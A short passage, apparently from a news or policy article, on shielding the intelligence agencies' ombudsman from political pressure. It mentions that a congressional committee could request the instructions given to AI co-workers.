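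All of these measures depend on someone who can act on them without fear of the people being investigated. Curlee points out that the ombudsman for the intelligence agencies reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. She would give the office an inspector general's protections and direct access to Congress. She admits that any reform may be unable to restrain an administration willing to bend the law. When Himes's committee begins its investigations in January, it could ask for the instructions given to the AI co-workers as well as the staff surveys.
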